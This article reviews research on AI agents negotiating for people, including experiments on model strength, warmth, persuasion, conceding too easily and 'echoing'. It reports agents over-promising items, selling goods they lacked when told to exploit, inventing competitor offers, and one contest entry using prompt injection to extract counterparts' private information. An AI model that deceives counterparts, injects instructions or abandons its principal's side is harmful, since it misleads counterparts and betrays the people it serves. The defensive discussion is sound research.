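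Developers have since replaced all nine models, so the rates in the table are probably a poor guide to what a customer would meet now. But newer models still make commitments they cannot keep. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 trading agents and gave each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, control of the same 20 traders for a simulated week. Under ordinary instructions, all five tried to promise a single item to several buyers. The platform didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so the agent had to keep track of its own promises. Each negotiation could look sensible when checked separately from the others.

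### Opus against Haiku

The clearest evidence that a stronger agent gets better terms comes from trades in real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 of its employees, each with $100 to spend, let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

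Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants learned which market was real only afterwards, and then exchanged the goods. All agents in that market used Opus, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

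The parallel markets let Anthropic compare prices for the same item. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

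Random assignment makes it unlikely that the Opus users got better prices because they had better goods or more appealing instructions. But the agents chose their own trading partners, so some of the advantage may have come from finding better offers rather than bargaining harder. All the agents were Claude models, and colleagues trading low-stakes goods such as ping-pong balls have less reason to bargain ruthlessly than a firm defending its fees.

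The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. They also ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which models were used. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That difference could easily be due to chance, but a sample this small could also have missed a real preference.

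It isn't surprising that they failed to notice. The real market had 186 deals among 69 people, or between five and six per person, so a disadvantage of about $2.50 per deal comes to roughly $14 in total. A customer who gets $60 back on her cancellation fee has even less evidence of a loss, because she never sees the $68 that another agent would have obtained, so the loss can't prompt her to switch to a better agent.

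### Tough instructions

Some of Anthropic's participants asked their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be nice. The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of selling an item or on the price buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the remaining gain was about $1 and could have been chance.

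Participants chose their own instructions, so this comparison is weaker than the one between Opus and Haiku. It also doesn't show that instructions are useless. Liang and Xu's agents divided the surplus very differently when their discount factors changed, and in a large competition run by MIT researchers, the strategy in the prompt mattered a great deal. Instructions may differ in effect because a discount factor or an asking price changes which offers an agent should accept, while "negotiate hard" mainly changes the agent's tone.

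When Wang and colleagues told agents to exploit other traders, average earnings rose from $20 to $33 per simulated week. Most of the extra money came from selling goods the agents never had. The share of their agreed sales that went through with goods missing or their condition overstated rose from 15% to 33%.

### Does the stronger agent always win?

Zhu and colleagues also found that stronger models had an advantage, which was larger against weak sellers than against weak buyers. They paired DeepSeek-R1, the strong agent, with three weaker models and compared 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when it bought from a copy of itself, while weak sellers got 7% to 14% less than that copy did. In the wider tournament, the choice of seller model also affected the price more than the choice of buyer model.

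The 14% that Zhu and colleagues describe as lost profit is, in their figures, a fall in the average price. The loss of profit would be much larger. If the average discounts in these cases applied to the Camry, a DeepSeek-R1 seller facing a copy of itself would make about $3,750 over cost, and a GPT-3.5 seller facing DeepSeek-R1 would make about $715. The average prices are above $1.2 million, so they mostly reflect house prices.

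Better terms don't always bring higher profit, because a tough seller also loses deals. In the same tournament, o3 was the strongest negotiator on price but closed fewer deals than most of the others, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 earned the most profit. GPT-4o-mini had the highest margin per sale but completed only about 37% of its negotiations. Similarly, in *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where newer models bargain with simulated suppliers, the agents that captured the most surplus per deal were also the ones that occasionally held out until the talks collapsed.

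Liang and Xu tested the advantage of a stronger model within one provider's range by pairing GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini:

| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |

The stronger model did better in both roles, but the size of its advantage depended on the opponent. Upgrading the buyer added about ten percentage points to its share of the surplus against GPT-5-mini and less than three against GPT-5.2. If the $50 surplus in the fee dispute divided the same way, a customer in the buyer's position would gain $1.35 by upgrading against a strong agent. This is the only pair from a single provider that Liang and Xu tested, so it can't establish a rule for the other two.

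Between providers, the results depend heavily on the role. Liang and Xu paired the three flagships in both directions, with 240 negotiations for each combination. The table adds the results for each flagship against its own copy, and shows the buyer's share of the surplus:

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
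| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Of the three models, Qwen3-Max got the best terms as a buyer against every seller, but it also gave away the most as a seller to every buyer. Gemini-3-Pro did best across both roles, with about 56% of the surplus against GPT-5.2 and 59% against Qwen3-Max. A firm that gets good results using Qwen3-Max to buy supplies could therefore lose money by using it to sell.

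When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Sellers got the larger share with all three OpenAI models and buyers did with all three Alibaba models, while Google's models stayed fairly close to an even split. These differences persisted when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language alone can't explain them. Liang and Xu don't identify the cause, which could be the training data or how each company refines its models. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), buyers using DeepSeek-R1 conceded more readily than buyers using Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, but the two models behaved more alike as sellers.

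Liang and Xu conclude that a provider's profile can override capability, but their experiment supports a narrower claim because the cross-provider test used only three flagship models and never matched a weak model from one provider against a strong one from another. Zhu and colleagues did run such matches, and DeepSeek-R1 beat much weaker models from OpenAI and Alibaba in both roles. Across the models they compared, bargaining results also correlated strongly (0.93) with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A large gap in general ability therefore seems to predict who gets the better terms, though the provider and the role can matter more between models of similar ability.

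The settings also differ. Liang and Xu's agents received nothing if they failed to agree, so the experiment provides little evidence about disputes like the customer's, where each side has a fallback at the bank. Anthropic's participants could keep their belongings, and Zhu's buyers could walk away, but neither experiment had a theoretical benchmark for how the surplus should be divided.

### Training for the job

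No published study appears to have repeated any of these three experiments with the models of late 2026. But newer work has compared the effects of general ability and training specifically for bargaining, which the three experiments did not do.

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) of Fin, Intercom's AI customer-service business, trained four of Google's Gemma 4 models as sellers. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. The reward was the final contract's value to the seller, with a penalty for ending without a deal. Each seller then took part in 1,152 negotiations over contracts with seven to ten terms, against buyers running on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. A score of 1 meant the seller's best possible contract, 0 its worst, and −0.3 no deal.

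The Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a language model, scored 0.525 before any bargaining training. Playing as the seller, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.504, although both are far more capable in general. After about 7,000 practice negotiations, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.601. A trained Gemma model with 4.5 billion parameters, small enough for a single graphics processor, did about as well as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. Larger Gemma models scored higher than smaller ones both before and after training, much as GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5-mini.

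Tabacof and Joglekar call the comparison with the large models exploratory. They trained each version only once, and in some negotiations the large models sold to copies of themselves. The reward they used in training also made any contract better than none. A firm's agent trained this way might pay a customer $110 to settle a dispute when letting it go to the bank would have an expected cost of $90.

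*Learning to Sell* (2026) reports a similar gain in a market where one seller has three items, three possible buyers and only seven messages to send. After training, a 30-billion-parameter model captured 34% of the available surplus. GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, captured 20%, about the same as the smaller model before training. But the untrained model violated its instructions in 23% of cases, and GPT-5.4 in none. Part of the trained model's advantage came from making more of its deals with the buyer who valued the item most.

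A firm that handles thousands of cancellation disputes has the records to train an agent specifically for them, and enough money at stake to justify it. The customer's assistant is general-purpose and also has to book dentist appointments and compare flights. Neither experiment involved refunds, but both suggest that even if the customer pays for a more capable general assistant, it may not match a smaller model trained for these disputes.

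## Tactics that work on another agent

A customer can't train a bargaining model over one $120 fee, but she can tell her assistant how to behave. Rudeness may work against her even when the listener is a machine. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that many people who entered a negotiation competition at MIT in February 2025 were mostly wrong to expect a ruthless agent to do best.

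### The MIT competition

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), more than 250 people each wrote a prompt for a negotiating agent. They practised on the sale of a used lamp, tried their prompts on a sale they had not seen before, and revised them. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The published results cover more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

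Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so one agent could beat another only through its prompt or by luck. Vaccaro and colleagues chose it partly for its low cost and partly because it followed prompts more faithfully than other OpenAI models in pilot tests. They ranked the agents on how much value they claimed, how much value the two sides created together, how the counterpart rated the experience, and how few turns they needed.

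The analysis centres on two traits from psychology. A warm negotiator is friendly and shows an understanding of the other side's needs, while a dominant one presses its own interests. A negotiator can be both. Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for how strongly it emphasised warmth, and one of the researchers independently rated some of the prompts as a check. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated how warmth and dominance each related to an agent's results. These results are only associations, because people chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other respects.

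### More deals on worse terms

Warm agents reached significantly more deals, and their counterparts rated them more highly. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents claimed less for themselves and dominant agents claimed more. The rental and job negotiations covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions, and warm agents earned more overall because the extra deals outweighed the worse terms. The fee dispute is closer to the chair sale, where the agents had only a price to settle and Vaccaro and colleagues don't report the same overall gain.

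Warmth probably helped because the counterpart could leave. The standard instructions told every agent that it could walk away, and many did when they met "The Art of the Deal", an entry instructed to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. That entry lost so many deals that it struggled to claim value, according to MIT Sloan. "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to build rapport above all, then use everything it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. It did well at reaching deals, claiming value and pleasing its counterparts.

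Warm agents may get worse average terms partly because they close deals that ruthless agents lose, and not only because they are soft. Suppose a ruthless agent and a warm one both face a counterpart with little room to compromise. The ruthless agent loses the deal, so this case is left out of its average gain per deal. The warm agent closes the deal for a small gain, which lowers its average even though it did better than the ruthless agent.

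A firm's agent may not be free to walk away from a customer, just as the insurance worker in California had to stay on the line. Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, as saying that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay however badly the other behaves. The choice of model could also matter. GPT-4o-mini often failed to close deals in Zhu and colleagues' tournament, so an agent that kept it talking had a lot to gain. Among the Claude agents in Anthropic's office market, aggressive instructions made no clear difference to the chance of a sale.

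Research on people doesn't settle how warm an agent should be. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, cite work by Jeong, Minson and colleagues, who found that warm communication brought worse economic results in price-only bargaining. Kopelman, Rosette and Thompson found that displaying positive emotion helped close deals. Sinaceur and Tiedens found that anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives. Vaccaro and Curhan propose varying AI agents' warmth and dominance separately, in small steps, and pairing every combination with every other. That would remove the competition's main weakness, which was that the entrants chose the traits. The best mix might still differ between models.

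### Would hard bargaining spread?

The competition tested each agent against one particular set of opponents, and nobody could rewrite a prompt after the final round. Its results therefore don't show whether people would copy the successful entries, or whether those entries would still succeed once others had copied them. A simple version of the fee dispute, with invented numbers, helps show what the answers depend on.

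Suppose every agent is either warm or hard, and each pair has the $50 surplus to divide. Two warm agents split it evenly, a hard agent paired with a warm one gets $40 of it, and two hard agents never settle.

| | Against a warm agent | Against a hard agent |
|---|---|---|
| A warm agent gains | $25 | $10 |
| A hard agent gains | $40 | $0 |

When everyone else is warm, a hard agent earns $40 rather than $25, so other principals copy it. Hard agents then meet each other more often, and when they do, they fail to settle and earn nothing. The copying stops when 60% of agents are hard, because both types then earn $16 on average: 0.4 × $40 for a hard agent, and 0.4 × $25 + 0.6 × $10 for a warm one. If everyone had stayed warm, each would have earned $25.

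If warm agents walk away from half of their negotiations with hard ones, a hard agent's average gain against a warm agent falls to $20, less than the $25 it would get by being warm. Hard bargaining is the worse choice at any walk-away rate above 37.5%. "The Art of the Deal" seems to have studied a group of agents like this.

But an agent that walks away gives up the $10 it could have had. A customer with a single dispute would rather take the $10, so she might tell her agent never to walk away from an acceptable offer. If enough principals do the same, hard bargaining becomes profitable again.

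### The winning entry

The overall winner, NegoMate, relied on preparation. Its designer used chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Before each negotiation, NegoMate worked through its role and goals, the importance of each issue, the range of acceptable prices and when to walk away. It also considered what the counterpart probably wanted and compared several strategies. Its prompt included an instruction to hide all of this from the other side.

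NegoMate earned the most points in the negotiations with several issues. It ranked near the top for value created, and its counterparts gave it the second-highest ratings of any agent. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, it did the sort of preparation that negotiation textbooks have recommended for decades but that people rarely do thoroughly every time.

Many newer models reason before answering by default, so a customer may now get part of this benefit from an ordinary assistant. But knowing what the counterpart wants isn't enough. Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *When Agents Meet* that sellers in a ten-issue car negotiation did worse when researchers told them the buyer's priorities.

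### Persuasion, deception and prompt injection

"Inject+Voss", one of the best agents at claiming value, used prompt injection, which would make no sense against a person. Prompt injection is text placed in a message so that an AI system reading it treats it as an instruction. The agent used it to get counterparts to disclose private information about their bargaining positions. Those counterparts also rated it in the bottom 12% of all agents, which lowered its overall ranking. A customer who wants her $120 back and never expects to deal with the firm again would care little about those ratings, so the competition's scoring probably understates how tempting it is to copy this agent.

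A successful injection makes an agent follow instructions from the other side. With the two older tactics, persuasion and deception, the agent still follows its own principal's mandate, though a deceived agent applies it to the wrong facts. An agent persuades when it gives its counterpart something to weigh, for example that the customer has paid on time for nine years. It deceives when it supplies false information, as the Business Insider reporter's agent did when it made up cheaper offers from competitors.

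Each tactic needs a different defence. A precise mandate leaves less room for persuasion, and the firm's agent can check a claim about the notice period against the account. Neither helps much against injection, because the attack changes the instructions the agent would follow when checking. A refund cap in the firm's payment software would still hold, since it doesn't depend on anything the agent has read. Secrets are harder to protect. An agent can't reveal a limit it has never seen, so a firm might keep the limit out of the prompt and have separate software approve or reject each offer.

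GPT-4o-mini was chosen because it follows prompts faithfully, which may also make it unusually easy to hijack, so it is a poor guide to newer systems. No published study seems to have measured how well late-2026 models resist prompt injection by a negotiating counterpart. Any measurement would soon be out of date because developers and attackers both keep adapting.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulates markets in which customers' agents deal with agents for competing businesses. Some businesses used false credentials, invented reviews or scare stories about competitors, and others used a weaker or stronger form of prompt injection. Bansal and colleagues report vulnerabilities across the models they tested, which included GPT-4o and several open-source models.

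### Pictures that change an agent's choice

Ordinary sales talk can also persuade an agent, and more easily when it comes with a picture. *MMPersuade* (Qiu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in 450 scenarios. A third of these involved sales, such as promoting a local coffee shop to someone who prefers Starbucks. Another third were about subjects such as health and politics, and the rest were about false factual claims.

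The persuader's messages were prepared in advance and did not adapt to the model's replies. Qiu and colleagues presented the same arguments as text alone, as text with a written description of a picture, and as text with the picture itself. In the sales scenarios, GPT-4o rated the model's agreement from 1 to 5 after each of six turns, and a 4 or 5 counted as successful persuasion.

One of their scores is higher when persuasion is earlier and stronger. It is the agreement rating when the model is first convinced, divided by 5 and then by the number of turns so far. A model that reaches a rating of 4 in the second turn scores 0.4, one that reaches it in the fourth turn scores 0.2, and one that never reaches it scores 0. For false claims, the score uses the probability the model gave to the false answer instead of the agreement rating. Qiu and colleagues ran these conversations for ten turns,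 and only when the model knew the truth at the start.

| Model | Sales, text | Sales, picture | False claims, text | False claims, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.205 | 0.436 | 0.057 | 0.186 |
| GPT-4o | 0.278 | 0.453 | 0.053 | 0.136 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.073 | 0.155 | 0.134 | 0.193 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.073 | 0.214 | 0.110 | 0.228 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.208 | 0.304 | 0.101 | 0.331 |
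| Llama-4-Scout | 0.243 | 0.354 | 0.096 | 0.273 |

Pictures made every model easier to persuade, and in the sales scenarios they had a larger effect than written descriptions. The table also suggests that resistance to persuasion and resistance to deception are separate abilities. With text alone, GPT-4o was the easiest to persuade with sales talk but the hardest to convince of something false, and Gemini-2.5-Pro was the reverse. A firm that tests its agent only against lies could miss how susceptible it is to honest persuasion.

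Venkit and colleagues, who work at Salesforce, summarised this research in December 2026. They put the gain from images in sales scenarios at about 17% but don't explain how they calculated it. Every model's sales score in the original paper rose by more than that. They also say that stronger models are more vulnerable to visual manipulation. The original results for false claims support this for the GPT and Llama pairs, but Gemini-2.5-Pro was less vulnerable to images than the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash.

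In the main sales test, each model played a person making their own choice. Qiu and colleagues also tested three models as customers' agents, telling them to act as assistants and keep strictly to the user's stated preference. With this instruction, the advantage of pictures over text almost disappeared for GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick. For Gemini-2.5-Pro it fell only from 0.135 to 0.109, on a version of the score that penalises late persuasion less. The effect of one sentence in a mandate can therefore vary widely between models.

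In the sales scenarios, appeals to reciprocity, the urge to return a favour, were the most effective, while appeals to authority were among the weakest. For example, the customer's agent might treat a firm's $30 goodwill credit as a favour that deserves a concession, even though $30 is less than the customer would accept.

Pictures can also sway an agent without any conversation. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) found that carefully edited images significantly shifted models' choices in head-to-head comparisons. This matters a great deal when an agent shops online.

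### One persuader among many agents

An agent may also pass on what it has come to believe. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), the other Salesforce study of persuasion, placed agents in networks of 18 to 42 members, modelled on Twitter. One agent argued for a policy statement, as instructed, and never changed its view. The others could post, comment, like and repost for ten rounds. After each round, the researchers asked every other agent the same question and used the probabilities of its possible answers to score its view from 0 (against) to 1 (for). They ran 4,400 simulations with 55 statements, five networks and four models from OpenAI and Google. Half the simulations had a second persuader on the opposite side.

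With one persuader, 69% to 83% of the other agents in the four sparser networks moved at least a tenth of the scale towards its position. In the densest network, only 22% to 52% did. With an opponent added, 57.8% of GPT-4o agents started near neutral and then swung back and forth, about three times the share with one persuader.

It is less clear that the persuader's messages caused the movement in the one-sided runs. Agents that saw more of its messages did not consistently move further. The main experiment also had no network without a persuader, so discussing the statement may have moved some agents by itself. The link is much clearer with two persuaders. In all four models, each extra message an agent saw was associated with a small shift towards the sender's side. Over ten rounds, the shifts associated with one side's messages added up to between 0.16 and 0.32 on the scale. Messages that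 other agents passed on were usually associated with much smaller shifts.

Agents almost never announced that they had changed sides. Only 0.18% of their messages did so, and someone reading the conversation would have missed most of the changes. The same could happen if the firm's agent has to ask a second agent to approve a refund above $90. If the customer's agent has persuaded the firm's agent, the second agent may read a one-sided summary of the case with no sign that the firm's agent has changed sides.

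Venkit and colleagues conclude that one compromised or overly persuasive outside agent "will not stay contained" in a company's systems. The simulations support a weaker claim, because the agents discussed public policy, had no client to protect and lost nothing by changing their minds. Unlike these agents, a firm's agent with a written refund policy has reasons to resist persuasion.

### Answering first

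In *Magentic Marketplace*, the most successful tactic required no argument. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. In the restaurant version, each customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two features such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, asked their agents about prices and features, and paid for one of the offers it received. A meal was worth nothing to the customer if it lacked anything they had asked for.

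When Bansal and colleagues gave the customers' agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the best possible result. But all the models strongly favoured the first offer, which the researchers say gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

This may help explain why more choice made customers worse off. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates its ability. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list led agents into more conversations with unsuitable businesses, whose offers arrived early and were accepted.

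A business can copy a rival's fast replies more easily than its negotiating skill. Once all its rivals answer instantly, a business gains no advantage by doing the same, but it still loses if it takes time to prepare a better offer. Customers can change this by telling their agents to collect several offers before choosing, if the agents follow the instruction. In the fee dispute, the customer can deal with only one firm, so speed gives the firm no advantage. Speed would matter when she sends the same agent to find a new broadband contract.

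## Giving in, changing sides and colluding

An agent that can spot every trick can still fail its principal in a polite negotiation. Suppose the firm would pay up to $90 to settle a dispute, but its agent says $45 is the most it can offer. If the customer's agent thanks it and accepts, the firm's records will show a resolved dispute, even though the customer could have received up to $45 more.

An agent may concede too easily. It may also start to speak or act for its counterpart's side, which researchers call echoing. Competing sellers' agents may engage in tacit collusion, keeping prices high without an explicit agreement. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, a 2026 test of agents that bargain for individual users, concludes that reaching an agreement does not prove that an agent represented its user faithfully.

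### Conceding too easily

*Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes an extreme case. A seller whose goods had cost it 35 asked for 70. The buyer, running on GPT-5.1, valued the goods at 41.4 and offered 32. When the seller came down to 55, the buyer accepted. A safeguard blocked the trade, which would have lost the buyer 13.6.

Most excessive concessions stay within the principal's limits, so a safeguard that only enforces those limits won't catch them. In Zhu and colleagues' tournament, for example, many buyer agents stopped bargaining as soon as the price came within budget.

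*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, a Salesforce paper, shows how such concessions come about. A buyer and a seller, both running on Qwen3-235B, had to agree on the price of a car and nine other terms, such as the model, interior, warranty and delivery date. Each had randomly drawn private priorities. In some negotiations, one or both agents also received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. In the scores below, 0 is a side's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal.

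| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Buyers who had the information gained almost nothing from it, and sellers who had it did worse than sellers who did not. It should have helped both, because an agent that has it can give up terms it cares little about in exchange for ones it wants.

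Each row covers 100 negotiations, which is enough to be fairly confident that buyers gained when the seller was informed. The seller's own loss and the rise in failed deals from 13% to 22% are less certain. When the researchers reran the "neither" condition for another test, only 5% of negotiations failed, so two runs of the same set-up differed by almost as much as that rise.

The sellers understood what the buyers wanted. Halfway through a negotiation, informed agents identified the other side's main priorities in their written reasoning with roughly 70% accuracy. But sellers mostly used this knowledge to please the buyer. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost nothing in return, as the final price was within $1,000 of the price in deals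 where the buyer gave way. The first price either agent named predicted the final price much better than the agents' actual priorities did.

The researchers also had both agents write down, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. The deals were no more efficient, and the failure rate among informed agents was 20% instead of 13%.

Giving in doesn't necessarily reduce the total gain. Vaccaro and Curhan describe a study in which groups of people and groups of language-model agents earned about the same overall. The agents made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. But the customer with the $120 fee cares about her own share of the gain.

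### Does training for helpfulness cause it?

Venkit and colleagues attribute the sellers' results to agreeableness. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests one possible explanation for how training could produce a weak negotiator. Developers commonly use human feedback to train models to give answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer agreeable ones. A model trained this way may concede early or accept the counterpart's view of the dispute, even when that is poor strategy.

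An agreeable manner can be expensive in a negotiation. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), agents with different personalities negotiated a refund on a $120 claim. Buyers prompted to be agreeable eventually gave up more than 40% of the claim, while disagreeable buyers gave up less than 10% for most of the conversation. The agreeable buyers reached agreement more often. These differences came from prompts, so they are weak evidence about the effects of training.

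At Microsoft, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, also argue that a pleasant assistant's habits make it a poor delegate. To correct this, they trained a small model on the outcomes of practice negotiations. When the model acted as a buyer, training raised the share of its opening offers that were below its target price from 3% to 78%, which gave it more room to concede. In one of six tasks, its score rose from 0.17 to 0.84, slightly above GPT-4.1's, although GPT-5.5 scored 0.99 without this training. The experiment shows that training can correct weak opening offers, but not that helpfulness training caused them, because a model that had never learned to haggle would improve in the same way.

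Some results don't fit this explanation well. The same model played both sides of the car negotiation, yet it accommodated its counterpart when selling but held back when buying. A general urge to please should have affected both roles. The provider may also matter, because Alibaba's models gave away more as sellers in Liang and Xu's experiments too. Agents also sometimes refuse deals they should take. In *Who Should Know What?*, a seller running on Claude Sonnet 5 turned down 26 for goods that had cost it 22.4, and ended up with nothing.

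*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models in a range of simple games. Models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, did not demand less when they bargained. *Coopshift* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of training because it compares versions of the same models from successive training stages. In three games, the version with the final alignment training cooperated more than its predecessor when a game was played once but less when it was repeated. Such games are only a rough guide to bargaining, but the results suggest that training a model to be cooperative doesn't simply make it give in.

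A reward for closing deals could also make an agent bargain weakly, even if it has no desire to please. In a pilot study in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), training two models on examples doubled their share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the number of deals but erased most of the gain in surplus share. Part of the reward was zero both for sensibly walking away and for accepting a bad deal, so the training favoured any agreement. A company that judges its agent by the number of cases it resolves creates a similar incentive.

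These causes could all operate at once, and no experiment has separated them. Greater general ability doesn't seem to be enough to overcome them. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), large reasoning models, including GPT-5.4, closed at least 91% of deals, about as many as a much smaller model trained for bargaining, but captured less of the value.

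### Echoing

An echoing agent has changed sides, unlike one that concedes too easily but still speaks for its principal. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, define echoing as abandoning an assigned role and adopting the counterpart's language, viewpoint or aims. In the fee dispute, the firm's agent might offer a $30 credit, and the customer's agent might reply that it has applied the credit and ask whether it can help with anything else. The firm's agent could then reasonably close the case.

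Shekkizhar and colleagues had GPT-4o read each complete conversation and judge whether either agent had said something that belonged to the other role, which they call echoing. If so, GPT-4o identified the agent and the first message where this happened. A compromise alone did not count. People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o in 91.1% of cases. Other models applied different thresholds, however. On a separate sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of conversations and GPT-4.1 found it in 46%. The differences between agents are therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

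The experiment paired 22 versions of the customer's agent with three of the seller's, for a total of 66 configurations. The customer's agents ran on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, some of them at several levels of reasoning effort. In more than 2,500 conversations, they bought cars, booked hotel rooms, ordered industrial supplies or played a patient consulting a doctor.

In the three commercial settings, echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model and setting. Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations whatever it was buying, and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. GPT-4o's rate was 58% for cars, 25% for hotels and 17% for supplies. Reasoning models echoed only slightly less often than the others, averaging 32.8% compared with 37.7%, and raising the reasoning effort made no difference. Most models never echoed in the medical consultations, perhaps because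 the roles of doctor and patient are harder to confuse.

Echoing typically began after about seven turns. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that the original instructions lose their influence as a conversation gets longer. But the later turns are also when the parties confirm a booking, which gives a customer's agent more opportunities to sound like a hotel clerk.

Customers' agents echoed more than sellers' agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the training data contain more examples of business roles. Chatbots also usually provide help rather than seek it, so a long, friendly exchange may pull a customer's agent back into that role. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the experiment included 22 versions of the customer's agent and only three of the seller's.

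Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in the conversations that ended in a completed transaction, which were about 93% of the total. A business that measured success in the usual way, by counting completed bookings, would therefore have recorded every case of echoing they found as a success.

### The hotel booking

In one conversation, a customer's agent running on Gemini-2.5-Flash was booking a room from a hotel's agent running on GPT-4o. The hotel's agent offered to add late checkout for $20, bringing the price to $160 a night. The customer's agent should have checked this against its budget and accepted, refused or haggled. Instead, it said it had saved the offer, told the hotel's agent which room it would get, and asked whether it could help with anything else or finalise the booking. The hotel's agent did not question this and confirmed the room at $160.

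The instructions that Shekkizhar and colleagues published for this task set a budget of $150 a night. The customer's agent gained a point for every dollar under budget, lost a point for every dollar over, and gained three points for late checkout. If the same instructions applied here, the room would have scored 10 points without late checkout and -7 with it (10 lost on price and 3 gained for late checkout), leaving the customer 17 points worse off.

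Echoing can also favour the customer. In one car sale, the dealer's agent asked for $35,500, plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer's agent replied, as if it were the dealer, that it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer's agent agreed, which saved the customer $1,000.

Clearer instructions did little to stop Gemini-2.5-Flash, the worst performer, from echoing. It echoed about as often when one version of the prompt told the customer's agent that it represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue.

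Changing the format of the replies worked better, reducing echoing to 9%. Each agent had to fill in two fields, first a short description of its own role and then its message, so every message came right after a reminder of the role. The software passed only the message to the other side. But Shekkizhar and colleagues tested this only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, not on Gemini, which had some of the highest rates. Developers have since released newer versions of all these models, so the ranking is probably out of date.

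### High prices without an agreement

Tacit collusion can greatly benefit the agents' principals at their customers' expense. A customer would face this risk when several firms compete to sell her a new broadband contract.

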